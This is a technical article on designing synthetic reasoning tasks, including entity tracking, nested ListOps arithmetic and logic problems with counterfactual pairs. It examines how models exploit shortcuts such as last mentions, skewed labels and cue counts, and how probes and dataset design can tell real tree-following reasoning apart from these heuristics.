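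Kim and Schuster compared models with a baseline that picks random objects from the sentences mentioning the box. Their best model without fine-tuning, a version of GPT-3.5, beat this baseline but was right only a little more than a quarter of the time after seven operations, so it didn't reliably follow even the last-mention rule. A fine-tuned T5 was almost perfect on the base version. On the harder version, nearly all its mistakes were on examples involving the unnamed contents, where the last-mention rule fails. But its accuracy dropped only slightly, so it had probably learned more than the rule.

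Later work kept using the base version. For example, *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) used it to compare models with and without extra training on code. An advantage on this test could mean that a model is better at finding last mentions.

### What models do with a removed object

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, examined the internal states of models as they solved Boxes problems. In CodeLlama-13B, a model trained on code, probes at the end of the prompt correctly identified whether an object was in the queried box almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes for the location of every object scored below 30%, compared with about 12% for guessing. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model keeps no running record of the boxes and gathers the relevant information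 once it reaches the question. They suspect the dataset encourages this by naming the objects in each operation.

They also found that when a sentence removes an object from a box, the model marks the object as removed from everywhere. This causes no errors in the original data, where each object exists only once. Tang and colleagues wrote three kinds of problem in which it should. The table shows how often each model wrongly left out the object, and whether the last-mention rule would give the right answer.

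| Problem | Last-mention rule | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hat from a box that doesn't contain it | Wrong | 84% | 49% |
| Remove one of two pills in different boxes | Wrong | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach, then put it in another box | Right | 62% | 1% |

The larger model makes almost all of its errors where the last-mention rule gives the wrong answer, as expected if it partly relied on that rule. CodeLlama seems to do something cruder, since it often leaves out the peach even though a later sentence brings it back. Neither pattern is visible in the models' accuracy on the original dataset.

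Language models can still be good at keeping track of things. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) compared models with 48 people on natural stories. A model with 410 million parameters did as well as the people, and contemporary models did far better. But to learn how a model does it, researchers need problems on which relying on last mentions gives a different answer from real tracking.

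### When shuffling makes the task too hard

Randomising the order of the premises removes position as a cue, but it can put a premise before the values it depends on. In most language models, each token can attend only to earlier tokens. If a problem starts with "c = 4 + b", the model can't work out *c* until it gets the value of *b* later in the text. A probe for the value of *c* on the first line will therefore fail, however well the model reasons.

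Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks* that premise order can determine whether a small model is able to solve a problem. Each problem gives links such as "A to B", "B to C", "C to D" and "D to E", and the model has to find where four steps from A lead. A three-layer model scored about 90% when "C to D" came after both "B to C" and "D to E", and about 20% otherwise.

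Premise order matters because of how information can travel through three layers. In the first layer, the model joins the two letters of each link. In the second, it looks up A and brings B to the end of the prompt. Also in the second layer, the position of "C to D" can receive information from "B to C" and "D to E" if both are earlier in the text. That position then holds the path from B to E, and in the third layer the model uses B to find E. If "D to E" comes later, no position holds both B and E in time for the third layer.

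Only a third of random orders meet this condition, so a researcher who shuffled the links and probed this model for the tree would mostly be using problems the model cannot solve.

This limit matters less for deeper models. Under the idealised rules of Tian and colleagues, a model with *L* layers can follow at least 2^(*L*−1) − 1 links presented in any order, which is three links for three layers and 2,047 for twelve. The 12-layer model of Lin and colleagues should therefore have had enough layers to follow five steps, though it also had to do the arithmetic. It more likely failed because it didn't learn the right procedure in training.

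One solution is to let every token in the problem attend to all the others, as Vompa and Tammet did. On problems from the labels-first sampler, this change raised the accuracy of direct answers by an average of 8.4 ± 7.1 percentage points. They also trained deeper models with this change and with written deductions as an extra training signal. The more layers these models had, the better a probe could identify from the whole problem which intermediate conclusions were provable. For a model whose tokens can attend only to earlier ones, the premises could instead be printed twice, so that each premise in the second copy comes after all the others in the first.

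Large pretrained models may be less sensitive to order. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that models given a written solution with its lines shuffled still reached about 78% accuracy, with or without instruction tuning. However, a written solution already contains the intermediate results, so a model can use it without working out which premise comes next.

### Choosing orders and testing the probe

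The safest design is to shuffle all the statements, including the distractors, separately for each problem and independently of their heights. A fixed reverse order is no better than a fixed forward order, because a probe can still predict height from position. A designer can check the shuffling by computing the average height at each position, which should be about the same throughout.

Discarding problems that the model gets wrong can bring the cue back. In the experiment by Tian and colleagues, the correctly answered problems would mostly be those where the third link comes late, so position would again help predict height. The check therefore has to cover the problems that remain for probing.

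If a probe has been trained on problems in a fixed order, the researcher should test it on orders it has not seen. Reversing the problem about Ivo is a particularly clear test. A probe that reads positions would give the fact height three and the last rule height zero, and would get all four statements wrong. This upside-down tree would show that the probe was reading positions. A lower score alone would be ambiguous, since a model that reads in one direction may process the reversed problem differently.

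For problems about changing states, the equivalent check is to run the last-mention rule on every problem and report the model's accuracy separately for those where the rule fails. Many of these problems come from operations that don't name their objects. In nested arithmetic, the researcher should likewise report results separately by the number of subtracted variables.

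## Which arithmetic operations make the nesting matter

A model can add numbers in any order and get the same total, which is probably how the small GPT-2 model of Lin and colleagues solved shuffled arithmetic problems without working out the variables. Nested arithmetic has the same weakness if the operation lets a model ignore the brackets and still answer correctly, because only the brackets define the tree. A correct answer is therefore evidence that the model followed the tree only if the operation makes the brackets affect the result.

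### Three tests for an operation

A designer can ask three questions about a nested expression task.

- Even answers: if the leaves are random digits, is every answer equally likely?
- Leaves: does changing any single leaf change the answer?
- Brackets: if the leaves keep their order and the brackets move, does the answer usually change?

If some answers are more common than others, a model can guess the common ones. It can also skip parts of the tree containing leaves that don't affect the answer, and if the brackets don't affect the answer, it can treat the whole expression as one flat list. Here are the four ListOps operations, each nested only inside itself.

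| Operation | Even answers | Every leaf matters | Brackets matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum (MAX) | No | No | No |
| Minimum (MIN) | No | No | No |
| Median (MED) | No | No | Yes |
| Sum modulo 10 (SM) | Yes | Yes | No |

The maximum of *n* random digits is 9 unless all of them are below 9, so it is 9 with probability 1 − 0.9^*n*, which is 27% for three digits and 41% for five. MIN returns 0 with the same probability. The median of three random digits is 4 about 15% of the time and 9 only about 3% of the time.

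Most leaves in a MAX list don't affect the result. If one of five random digits changes to a different random digit, the maximum changes only about a quarter of the time. Brackets don't affect the result either, because the largest of several maxima is the largest digit overall. They do matter for the median, since [MED 1 2 [MED 3 8 9 ] ] is 2 but [MED [MED 1 2 3 ] 8 9 ] is 8.

The modular sum, by contrast, gives evenly distributed answers as long as one leaf is uniformly random and independent of the others, and adding 3 to any leaf adds 3 to the answer, modulo 10. But [SM 4 [SM 7 2 ] 5 ] and [SM 4 7 2 5 ] both equal 8, so a model can ignore the inner brackets and still answer correctly.

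ListOps mixes the four operations, which makes the brackets matter more often. For example, [SM 4 [MAX 7 2 ] 5 ] is 6, while [SM 4 [MAX 7 2 5 ] ] is 1. Mixing doesn't ensure that the leaves affect the answer, because a single MAX or MIN near the root can make everything below it irrelevant.

### How much of a ListOps problem a model can skip

In the expression [MAX 3 [MIN 6 2 8 ] 9 [MED 1 5 7 ] ], the answer is 9 because the outer list contains a 9 and no value can exceed it. Changing the other seven leaves and both inner operations all at once would not affect the answer. The gold tree has three operations, but a model can answer correctly using only the outermost MAX and the 9 directly in its list.

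*The Neural Data Router* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) generates problems in which an expression of depth *k* requires computation down to depth *k*, but not every leaf has to affect the result.

The first word of a problem also hints at the label, because it names the operation at the root. Suppose the four operations are equally common at the root and each applies to five random digits. Guessing 9 for MAX, 0 for MIN, 4 for the median and any digit for the sum is right about 28% of the time. With ten digits per list, the same strategy scores at least 37%. Nangia and Bowman call ListOps a "ten-way balanced" problem, and the overall answers may well be fairly even. In the five-digit calculation, each digit is the answer between 9% and 13% of the time, and the skew appears only when the answers are separated by operation.

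This makes some published scores look less impressive. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) describes transformers as scoring around 30–40% on ListOps sequences of 500 to 600 tokens, against 10% for random guessing. A model that read only the first operation might do about as well. This estimate is rough because real lists contain nested lists as well as digits, but a researcher could easily run the baseline on the actual data.

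Irrelevant leaves may also explain a difference between tasks that Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) report in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*. They trained ordinary looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly, on expressions of depth one and two. At depth three, the models scored 37–43% on ListOps but only 10–23% on nested addition and multiplication modulo 10, though each figure comes from a single trained model, so the exact values don't mean much. A model that mishandles one inner list will often still be right on ListOps, whereas one wrong term always makes a sum wrong. At depth ten, the models were at or near chance on ListOps too, so by then they were no longer using even the root operation well.

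Multiplication has a similar problem, because the product of two random digits is 0 modulo 10 in 27% of cases, and multiplying by 0 makes the other operand irrelevant.

*Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2026) measured how many parameters a small transformer needs to learn each operation. MAX and MIN needed the fewest, and modular addition needed about ten times as many. The paper suggests that an operation is easier to learn when some answers occur more often than others, because a model can learn the common answers first and the rare ones later, while modular addition offers no such pattern.

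### The evidence that ListOps needs a tree

To argue that ListOps needs a tree, Nangia and Bowman compared two kinds of network. An LSTM reads the expression from left to right and keeps what it has read in a memory of fixed size. A TreeLSTM receives the gold tree and combines the parts in the order the tree gives. The TreeLSTM scored 98.7%, while the LSTM scored 74.4%, even with eight times as many dimensions.

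They attribute the gap between the LSTM and the TreeLSTM to memory. In the middle of an expression, the LSTM has to store the state of every list that is still open, so the amount it stores grows with the depth of the tree. The TreeLSTM has to store the state of only one list at a time. The average depth in the dataset is 9.6, which is a lot for a memory of fixed size.

The comparison shows that having the tree helps a great deal, but it is weaker evidence that no other procedure works. Nangia and Bowman built the dataset to make the gap large, and they note that a big enough LSTM could in principle solve it. Csordás and colleagues trained an LSTM on a million expressions of at most 50 tokens, and it scored 99% on new ones of up to depth five and 71% at depths seven and eight. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a successful LSTM is working out the inner values in tree order, which it could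 do without a built-in tree.

In the ListOps paper, Nangia and Bowman tested two models, RL-SPINN and ST-Gumbel, that have to choose their own trees. They compared these trees with the gold trees using an F1 score, which measures how many groupings they share. Random trees score 24.

| Model | Agreement with gold trees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RL-SPINN, 48 dimensions | 32.1 | 62.3% |
| RL-SPINN, 128 dimensions | 71.1 | 64.8% |
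| ST-Gumbel, 48 dimensions | 55.3 | 58.5% |
| ST-Gumbel, 128 dimensions | 57.3 | 61.0% |

The larger RL-SPINN found far better trees than the smaller one but was only 2.5 points more accurate. Across four runs of the larger version, agreement with the gold trees ranged from 18.5 to 71.1, while accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. So a model can get about 60% of the problems right with trees that are mostly wrong. In one example, RL-SPINN grouped three operations incorrectly but still gave the right answer, 7, because all three were modular sums.

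A model in *Cooperative Learning of Disjoint Syntax and Semantics* (2019) achieved near-perfect accuracy on ListOps when it learned to parse the expressions, while a version that failed to find the correct parser scored 64.7%. In *Ordered Memory*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2019) built a network around a stack, a memory in which the last item stored is the first retrieved. It learned to solve ListOps and recovered the gold trees with very high accuracy without being shown any trees.

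These results suggest that the networks can reach an accuracy in the sixties or seventies with almost any tree, and that only the remaining problems test whether the tree is right. However, unlike a transformer, these networks have to combine the parts of an expression along some tree, so a wrong tree directly hurts their accuracy.

### Looking for the tree inside transformers

Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues looked for the reasoning tree in BERT's attention in *Opening the Black Box* (2023). BERT scored only 61.6% on a version of ListOps with 200 to 400 tokens, apparently because it couldn't do modular addition. They therefore replaced the sum and the median with FIRST and LAST, which return the first or last item in a list, and accuracy rose to 95.1%.

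In layer 6, the digits in each list attended to that list's operator. In layer 10, much of the attention went to the digits that were the inner lists' answers, and the most attended digit was often the answer to the whole expression. Ballout and colleagues conclude that BERT solves the problems hierarchically, much as a person would.

The replacement operations make this hard to establish. All four return an item from their list, so the answer is always a digit in the text. As with the k-th smallest number, attention to the answer is weak evidence of how the model found it. In one of their examples, a MAX list contains an 8, a few smaller digits and two inner lists with no digit above 6, and the tokens attend to the 8. The 8 is correct, but it is also the largest digit in the expression, so a head could find it without evaluating either inner list.

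Another example is better evidence because its outermost operation is LAST, so only the final inner list affects the answer. Layer 10 still concentrated on the 9 in an earlier MAX list and the 8 in another, which are the correct results for those lists but don't affect the answer. A head that looked only for the final answer would not focus on them. This suggests that BERT evaluates the innermost lists, at least in the examples inspected. That is only one level of the tree, though, and BERT's procedure doesn't extend well to longer problems. After training on problems of 20 to 50 tokens, BERT scored 99.9% at that length and 52.5% on problems of 200 to 400 tokens.

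Csordás and colleagues found attention that followed several levels of nesting in a transformer with a gate that lets each position keep its value until the model needs it. In one problem, a MIN list contained a MAX list, and the model marked the result of the MAX as an argument of the MIN before computing the minimum. It did so even though the MIN list contained a 1 and the MAX list a 9, so the inner result could not have mattered and a model using shortcuts would have skipped it. But this architecture was designed to encourage such behaviour. In ordinary transformers, only parts of the same pattern appeared, and only on some examples.

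Ito and colleagues built the procedure for evaluating nested expressions into the model. Each pass finds the most deeply nested brackets by counting opening and closing brackets, restricts attention to the tokens inside them, and replaces each bracketed part with its value. After training on depths one and two, the model scored 100% up to depth 30, on expressions as long as 41,000 tokens. The ListOps version had only 4,416 parameters. A probe would find a perfect tree in the model's attention, and the model would be using it to compute the answer. The result shows that a transformer can follow the tree, but not that training on ListOps would make an ordinary transformer do so.

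Another way to look for tree order is to have a model fill in the inner values itself. Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, trained masked diffusion models to write down the value of every operation in a ListOps expression. These models start from a row of blanks and can fill them in any order. Kim and No compared filling in each level before the one above it with filling in whichever value the model was most confident about. With standard training, the models got 99.6% of the depth-five problems completely right with either order, and 33.0% at depth six, one level beyond the training data.

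If the model needed to see earlier values written out to compute later ones, the bottom-up order should have helped. One reason it didn't may be that some operations can be solved without working out every lower value. In the paper's example, a MAX is applied to 7 and to the MIN of 2 and 5. The MIN can't exceed 5, so the MAX is 7 whether or not the model has worked out the MIN. Or the model may have computed the lower values internally before writing anything, which would be consistent with its following the tree.

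### A running total in place of a tree

The clearest case of a network that gets the answers without following the reasoning tree comes from addition and subtraction alone. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (2017), Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema trained networks on fully bracketed expressions with whole numbers from −10 to 10. They described two strategies for reading such an expression from left to right.

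The recursive strategy follows the tree. It puts the current result and the pending operation on a stack whenever a bracket opens, then starts again from zero. When the bracket closes, it retrieves both and uses the operation to combine the saved result with the value of the bracket. The cumulative strategy keeps a running total and adds or subtracts each number as soon as it appears. It needs a stack to restore the previous sign after a bracket closes, but it never computes the value of a bracket.

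Here are both strategies on 8 − ((5 − 7) − 2), leaving out the outermost brackets.

| Number just read | Recursive: value so far in the bracket | Recursive: waiting on the stack | Cumulative: sign | Cumulative: running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | – | + | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 − | − | 3 |
| 7 | −2 | 8 − | + | 10 |
| 2 | −4 | 8 − | + | 12 |

At the end, the recursive strategy computes 8 − (−4) = 12, and the cumulative strategy already has 12. The inner nodes of the reasoning tree, −2 and −4, never appear in the running total.

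Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 gated recurrent units (GRUs), a relative of the LSTM, each with a memory of only 15 numbers. The training expressions had one, two, four, five or seven numbers. Most of the networks also handled other lengths up to nine, and their errors grew slowly with length. The researchers then trained linear probes, which they call diagnostic classifiers, to predict what each strategy would have stored at each step from the best network's memory at that step.

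On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one. A probe for the current sign was right at least 98% of the time for expressions with up to five numbers and 93% for those with nine. Hupkes and colleagues conclude that the network roughly follows the cumulative strategy.

They also report that the cumulative probe did very well on left-branching expressions, such as ((8 − 5) − 7) − 2, and badly on right-branching ones, such as 8 − (5 − (7 − 2)). The strategy predicts the opposite, since only left-branching expressions require it to return to an earlier sign.

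On a fully left-branching expression, the value of the current bracket and the running total are equal at every step, so success there can't show which strategy the network used. The two values differ on right-branching expressions, where the probe did worst. Most of the 5,000 test expressions were probably between these extremes, and the difference between 0.95 and 0.52 is too large to dismiss. The GRU also made larger errors on right-branching expressions, so the probe may have failed there because the network did. The network does not seem to have computed the tree's inner values in order, but it is less clear what it did instead.

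Like probing, this method can show that a model represents an intermediate value, but not that the model uses it. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained a transformer to extract a digit of a number written in another base. They could decode the intermediate values of the standard formula with linear probes, which made a step-by-step calculation plausible, but they treated this as a hypothesis to test with interventions. Similarly, *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) looks for the 9 in problems such as 2 + 3 × 3 among the ten tokens that each layer favours most. Small numbers might be among those tokens anyway, so the useful comparison is with small numbers that are not intermediate results.

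Hupkes and colleagues did well to write down a rival procedure and probe for both it and the recursive one. A researcher who probed only for the recursive values would have found a correlation of 0.52 and might have reported a partial tree.

### Building a better operation

Modular addition fails only the bracket test, so it is a natural starting point for finding an operation that passes all three. The obvious change is to subtract modulo 10 instead of adding.

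If *b* is fixed, *a* − *b* takes each of the ten values exactly once as *a* varies, and the same holds if *a* is fixed and *b* varies. The answers are therefore evenly distributed, and changing any one leaf changes the answer. Comparing (*a* − *b*) − *c* with *a* − (*b* − *c*) shows whether the brackets matter too.

- (*a* − *b*) − *c* = *a* − *b* − *c*
- *a* − (*b* − *c*) = *a* − *b* + *c*

(*a* − *b*) − *c* and *a* − (*b* − *c*) differ by 2*c*, which is 0 modulo 10 only when *c* is 0 or 5. Moving the brackets changes the answer for the other eight values of *c*, so nesting matters for subtraction.

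The cumulative strategy solves nested expressions that use only addition and subtraction. As in the problems of Lin and colleagues, a leaf changes sign once for every subtraction whose right-hand side contains it, so the whole expression is a signed sum.

Subtraction modulo 10 also has a small leak. Changing a number's sign doesn't change whether it is odd or even, so the answer is odd exactly when the sum of the leaves is odd. A model that ignores the brackets can therefore rule out half the answers. An odd modulus, such as 5, removes this leak.

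A less symmetrical operation might help. Let *a* ∘ *b* = α*a* + β*b* modulo *m*, where α and β are fixed numbers. Subtraction is the case α = 1, β = −1. Expanding the two groupings gives the following.

- (*a* ∘ *b*) ∘ *c* = α²*a* + αβ*b* + β*c*
- *a* ∘ (*b* ∘ *c*) = α*a* + αβ*b* + β²*c*

Every left turn on the path from the root multiplies a leaf by α, and every right turn multiplies it by β. A leaf reached by *l* left turns and *r* right turns therefore has the weight α^*l* β^*r*. A model can keep a running total and track the current weight instead of a sign. Adding a constant to the operation only adds a term that doesn't depend on the leaf values, so every operation in this family still reduces to a weighted sum.

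A designer can get outside the family by defining the operation with a Latin square, a table in which every row and every column contains each symbol exactly once. This guarantees evenly distributed answers, because a uniformly random operand makes the result uniformly random. It also guarantees that every leaf matters, because changing a leaf changes its parent, which changes the next node up, and so on to the root.

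The following table comes from subtracting modulo 5 and then swapping the results 0 and 1. The row is the left operand and the column is the right one.

| ∘ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The operation ∘ passes the bracket test. For example, (0 ∘ 1) ∘ 2 = 4 ∘ 2 = 2, while 0 ∘ (1 ∘ 2) = 0 ∘ 4 = 0. The two groupings agree on 25 of the 125 possible triples, or 20%, which is how often two answers picked at random from five options would agree.

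The table must also not be equivalent to a weighted sum. In (*a* ∘ *b*) ∘ (*c* ∘ *d*), the path to *b* goes left then right, and the path to *c* goes right then left. Any weighted sum therefore gives both leaves the weight αβ, so swapping them can't change the answer. With this table, (0 ∘ 1) ∘ (2 ∘ 0) = 4 ∘ 2 = 2, but swapping the middle leaves gives (0 ∘ 2) ∘ (1 ∘ 0) = 3 ∘ 0 = 3. So no α, β and constant reproduce the table. Renaming the digits first wouldn't help, because if the swap never changed the answer for the renamed digits, it would never change it for the originals either.

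However, this table is close to subtraction. A model that left out the swap would be right 60% of the time on one operation. On chains with random leaves, it would be right 44% of the time after two operations and 28% after five, compared with 20% for guessing. A larger Latin square drawn at random should be further from any weighted sum, and a designer can measure the distance by running the best weighted sum as a baseline.

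Transformers can learn arbitrary tables of this kind, at least with help. Both and colleagues shuffled the results in the addition table modulo 26, keeping *a* ∘ *b* equal to *b* ∘ *a*, and confirmed that moving the brackets changed the result for most triples. Small models learned the shuffled operation, which was nearly as hard to learn as ordinary modular addition. The models wrote out their intermediate steps and handled at most two levels of nesting, so this doesn't show that a model could learn a deeply nested version without writing out steps. The shuffle also didn't preserve the Latin square property, so changing a leaf would sometimes have had no effect.

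### Merging operations before their inputs are known

A model doesn't have to work from the leaves to the root, even when the operation is a Latin square that isn't a weighted sum. For example, evaluating ((2 ∘ 4) ∘ 0) ∘ 3 in tree order with the table above gives 2 ∘ 4 = 3, then 3 ∘ 0 = 3, then 3 ∘ 3 = 1.

A model could also begin by combining the last two operations. Applying "∘ 0" and then "∘ 3" turns 0 into 3, 1 into 2, 2 into 4, 3 into 1 and 4 into 0. The model can compute this mapping before computing 2 ∘ 4. Once it has found that 2 ∘ 4 = 3, it can look up the answer, 1, without computing (2 ∘ 4) ∘ 0 as a separate step. The three-layer model of Tian and colleagues similarly joined the later links of a chain before following the earlier ones.

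The cumulative strategy is a special case of storing a function of the part of the expression that is still missing. It stores that function compactly, as a total and a sign. After reading "8 − ((5 − 7) −", the network has a total of 10 and a plus sign, so the answer will be 10 plus whatever comes next.

The choice of operation affects how compact such a function can be. Subtraction modulo 5 gives ten possibilities, five totals with two signs each. A weighted sum modulo 5 gives at most 20, since the weight can take four values. The table above gives 120, which is every rearrangement of five digits. In that table, "∘ 0" swaps 0 and 1 and leaves the other digits alone, while "∘ 4" followed by "∘ 0" adds 1 modulo 5. Repeating and combining these two steps produces every rearrangement.

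A model that merges operations in this way therefore has to track five values instead of the one needed to follow the tree, or ten if the task uses all ten digits. That probably makes the strategy harder to learn than a running total. But five or ten values is not much information for a transformer, and merging operations early lets a model finish in fewer layers than it would need to work up a deep tree one level at a time.

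## Counterfactual pairs that differ in one premise and in the answer

In nested arithmetic, a designer can pick an operation that makes every leaf and bracket matter. The rules of deduction are fixed, so to make a particular fact or rule matter, the designer has to write problems whose answer depends on it. A counterfactual pair does this with two nearly identical problems that differ in a step the reasoning needs and have different answers. The true and false twins about Mira and Otto, with the conclusions of two rules swapped, were one such pair.

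### Pairs, paraphrases and balancing

A paraphrase also changes a problem slightly, but the answer stays the same. *ROBUSTLR* (Sanyal, Liao and Ren, 2022) tests models on both kinds of change. In one problem, Charlie is tall, and Erin is kind if Charlie is tall, so "Erin is kind" is true. Replacing the rule with its logical paraphrase, "If Erin is not kind, then Charlie is not tall", keeps the answer "true". Changing the original rule to require that Charlie be "tall and round" makes the answer "unknown", because the problem doesn't state whether Charlie is round.

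Counterfactual pairs should be used together with paraphrase tests. A model that ignored the rules and never changed its answer could pass every paraphrase test, and a model that changed its answer whenever the text changed would do well on counterfactual pairs.

Balancing works on groups of problems. For example, it ensures that half of the problems with 80 rules are true, but the true and false ones may differ in every other way. Pairing gives each true problem its own false partner. If the partners have exactly the same number of facts, number of rules and so on, any prediction based only on these counts is the same for both, so it is right for exactly one of them. Exact pairing therefore balances every combination of the matched cues at once, and avoids balancing them jointly, which gets harder as more cues are added.

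### Why deleting a premise is not enough

The obvious way to make a true query false is to delete a premise (a fact or rule) that its proof needs. We can try this on the following problem.

- Lena is patient. Lena is curious.
- If someone is patient, then they are careful.
- If someone is careful and curious, then they are thorough.
- If someone is careful, then they are neat.
- If someone is noisy, then they are hasty.
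- Query: Lena is thorough.

The answer is "true". Deleting the rule about careful and curious people makes it "false" under closed-world labels, but also leaves no rule that contains the word "thorough". A model could get both problems right by checking whether the query's adjective appears in any rule.

The designer therefore has to replace the deleted rule, for example with "If someone is neat and hasty, then they are thorough". Lena is neat, but nothing implies that she is hasty, so the query is still false.

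| | Original | Rule deleted | Rule replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | True | False | False |
| Facts | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rules | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Branching factor | 1.83 | 1.60 | 1.83 |
| Mentions of "thorough", with the query | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Rules that end in "thorough" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rounds of forward chaining | 2 | 2 | 2 |

After the replacement, none of these counts distinguishes the true problem from the false one.

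### Editing problems in both directions

Vompa and Tammet automated this kind of edit for the Horn-rule problems whose depths they had balanced. Random problems often have several proofs, so removing one rule may not make a provable query unprovable. Their program therefore repeats three steps up to 100 times.

1. It removes a fact or rule, choosing the one whose removal leaves the greatest logical depth.
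2. If it removed a rule, it adds another with the same conclusion 80% of the time. The new rule has different conditions, as deep as possible, that do not complete a proof. If it removed a fact, it adds another fact 90% of the time.
3. It stops if the query no longer has a proof.

The program sometimes leaves out the replacement because some problems, such as one with five adjectives that are all facts, could not otherwise become unprovable. If it still finds no suitable edit, it keeps the original problem.

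Turning a false problem into a true one is simpler. The program adds one rule that completes a proof at the right depth and removes an existing rule with the same conclusion. In the false problem about Lena, it could restore the original by adding the rule about careful and curious people and removing the one about neat and hasty people.

For labels-first problems, the program usually replaces a single rule. In 19.5% of the edits from provable to unprovable, no single removal works, so the program picks a different query instead. The new problem has the opposite answer, but the two problems aren't a counterfactual pair in the sense used here because their premises are the same.

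### What pairing does to the cues

Vompa and Tammet measured the correlation between each cue and the answer, where zero means no linear relationship. These are the results for rules-first problems.

| Cue | Original problems | Edited problems | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | .277 | −.247 | .019 |
| Mentions of the query's adjective | .431 | −.298 | .078 |
| Rules that end in the query's adjective | .486 | −.270 | .131 |
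| Branching factor | .082 | −.131 | −.021 |
| Ratio of rules to facts | −.139 | −.024 | −.100 |

The correlations mostly reverse in the edited problems because each edited problem has roughly the same counts as its original but the opposite answer. If the edits left a count unchanged, its correlation with the answer would reverse exactly. The correlation for the number of rules comes close to an exact reversal, but the correlation for the ratio of rules to facts does not. The edits must therefore change the ratio in a way that depends on the answer, and pairing removes little of that cue.

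The number of rules that end in the query's adjective remains the best predictor in the table. If this number followed a bell curve for each answer, guessing the answer from it would be right about 71% of the time on the original problems and 55% on the combined data.

Even an approximate match makes a cue harder to use. A linear classifier multiplies each count by a weight and adds the results. If two partners' counts differ by only ‖Δφ‖, the classifier needs weights satisfying ‖*w*‖ ≥ ε / ‖Δφ‖ to separate them by a margin ε. Halving the difference doubles the minimum weight size, and training normally discourages large weights. Vompa and Tammet give this argument in an appendix, but it covers only linear classifiers, and a transformer can compute non-linear functions of the counts.

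### Pairs helped only with a second training signal

Vompa and Tammet trained eight-layer models on rules-first problems and tested them on labels-first ones. Some models also learned to write a forward-chaining proof. The proof followed the direct answer in the training text, and a mask kept each from attending to the other, so the model could not copy the answer from the proof. The table shows how many percentage points the pairs added to direct-answer accuracy, averaged over several versions of the model.

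| Training | Depths 0–6 | Depths 7–12 |
|---|---|---|
| With written proofs | 7.1 ± 3.0 | 9.2 ± 2.3 |
| Without written proofs | −0.6 ± 7.8 | 2.2 ± 2.0 |

Within the training depths of zero to six, the pairs helped only models that also learned to write proofs.

Without written proofs, training on pairs could lower accuracy sharply. The simplest model scored 87.9% on new rules-first problems when trained without pairs and 55.7% when trained with them. On labels-first problems, it scored 56.8% and 58.2%, not far above chance either way. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a model that depends on cues has nothing left to learn from once the cues are gone. This would explain why the model trained without pairs did well on rules-first problems but not on labels-first ones. The same architecture scored 93.0% and 77.7% on the two kinds of problem when trained with both pairs and written proofs, so the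 low scores don't show that the model was too small for the task.

Pairing also doubles the training data, so Vompa and Tammet repeated the comparison with half as many originals. The gain on labels-first problems was still 8.2 points, but with a spread of 6.4 points over three runs, so its size is uncertain.

When writing out their proofs, models trained without pairs drew invalid conclusions more often than they missed valid ones. Training with pairs made the two errors about equally common. This makes sense because the edited problems contain rules that conclude with the query's adjective but whose conditions do not hold.

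These models needed written proofs in training, which may have taught them forward chaining directly. A reasoning tree found in one of them may be real, but it would not show that models trained only on answers build one.

### Models that overlook a missing premise

Pairs can also be used to test models trained on other data. Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50,000 synthetic problems, then tested them on paraphrases and on contrast sets, where the edits usually change the answer. Three computer science students answered a sample of the same problems. The scores are weighted F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each answer, weighted by how common that answer is.

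| | Problems like the training data | Paraphrases | Contrast sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | .99 | .89 | .46 |
| T5-11B | .94 | .83 | .61 |
| Students | – | .91 | .88 |

The low contrast scores come mostly from problems whose answer is "unknown". In the set that adds an "and" condition to a rule, T5-Large scored .93 on true problems and .13 on unknown ones. It seems to have answered as if the extra condition were not there.

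T5-Large scored below a trivial baseline on the "and" set and above it on the set that adds negations. In the "and" set, each group of one original and its six edited versions has two true answers, one false and four unknown. Always answering "unknown" would score .42, while T5-Large scored .37. On the set with negations, the same baseline would score .33, and T5-Large scored .40.

Sanyal and colleagues argue that cues are only part of the explanation. They retrained RoBERTa without the "unknown" problems, so that each set of facts and rules came with equally many true and false queries. Its contrast score, also measured without "unknown" problems, was .83, up from .47 but still well below its near-perfect score on problems like the training data.

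This control removes cues that depend only on the facts and rules, but not cues that also depend on the query, such as whether it contains "not". The rise to .83 is also weak evidence that the new training data helped. The original RoBERTa already scored between .76 and .93 on the true and false problems, so most of the rise probably comes from leaving the unknown problems out of the test.

In 2026, Juran and colleagues found the same weakness in a newer model, Qwen3-0.6B. They tested it on 201 groups of three problems. In each group, one problem has a provable query (correct answer "true"), one lacks a premise that every proof needs ("unknown"), and one has a negated query ("false"). The model tended to keep answering "true" when the premise was missing, even when the wording changed.

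The share of groups with all three answers right ranged from .18 to .34, depending on the training data. Random guessing would get about .04, and a model that always answered as if the missing premise were present would get zero. The best result came from training on a mixture that included problems with some facts hidden, but that mixture also had three times as many examples as the one that led to the .18 result.

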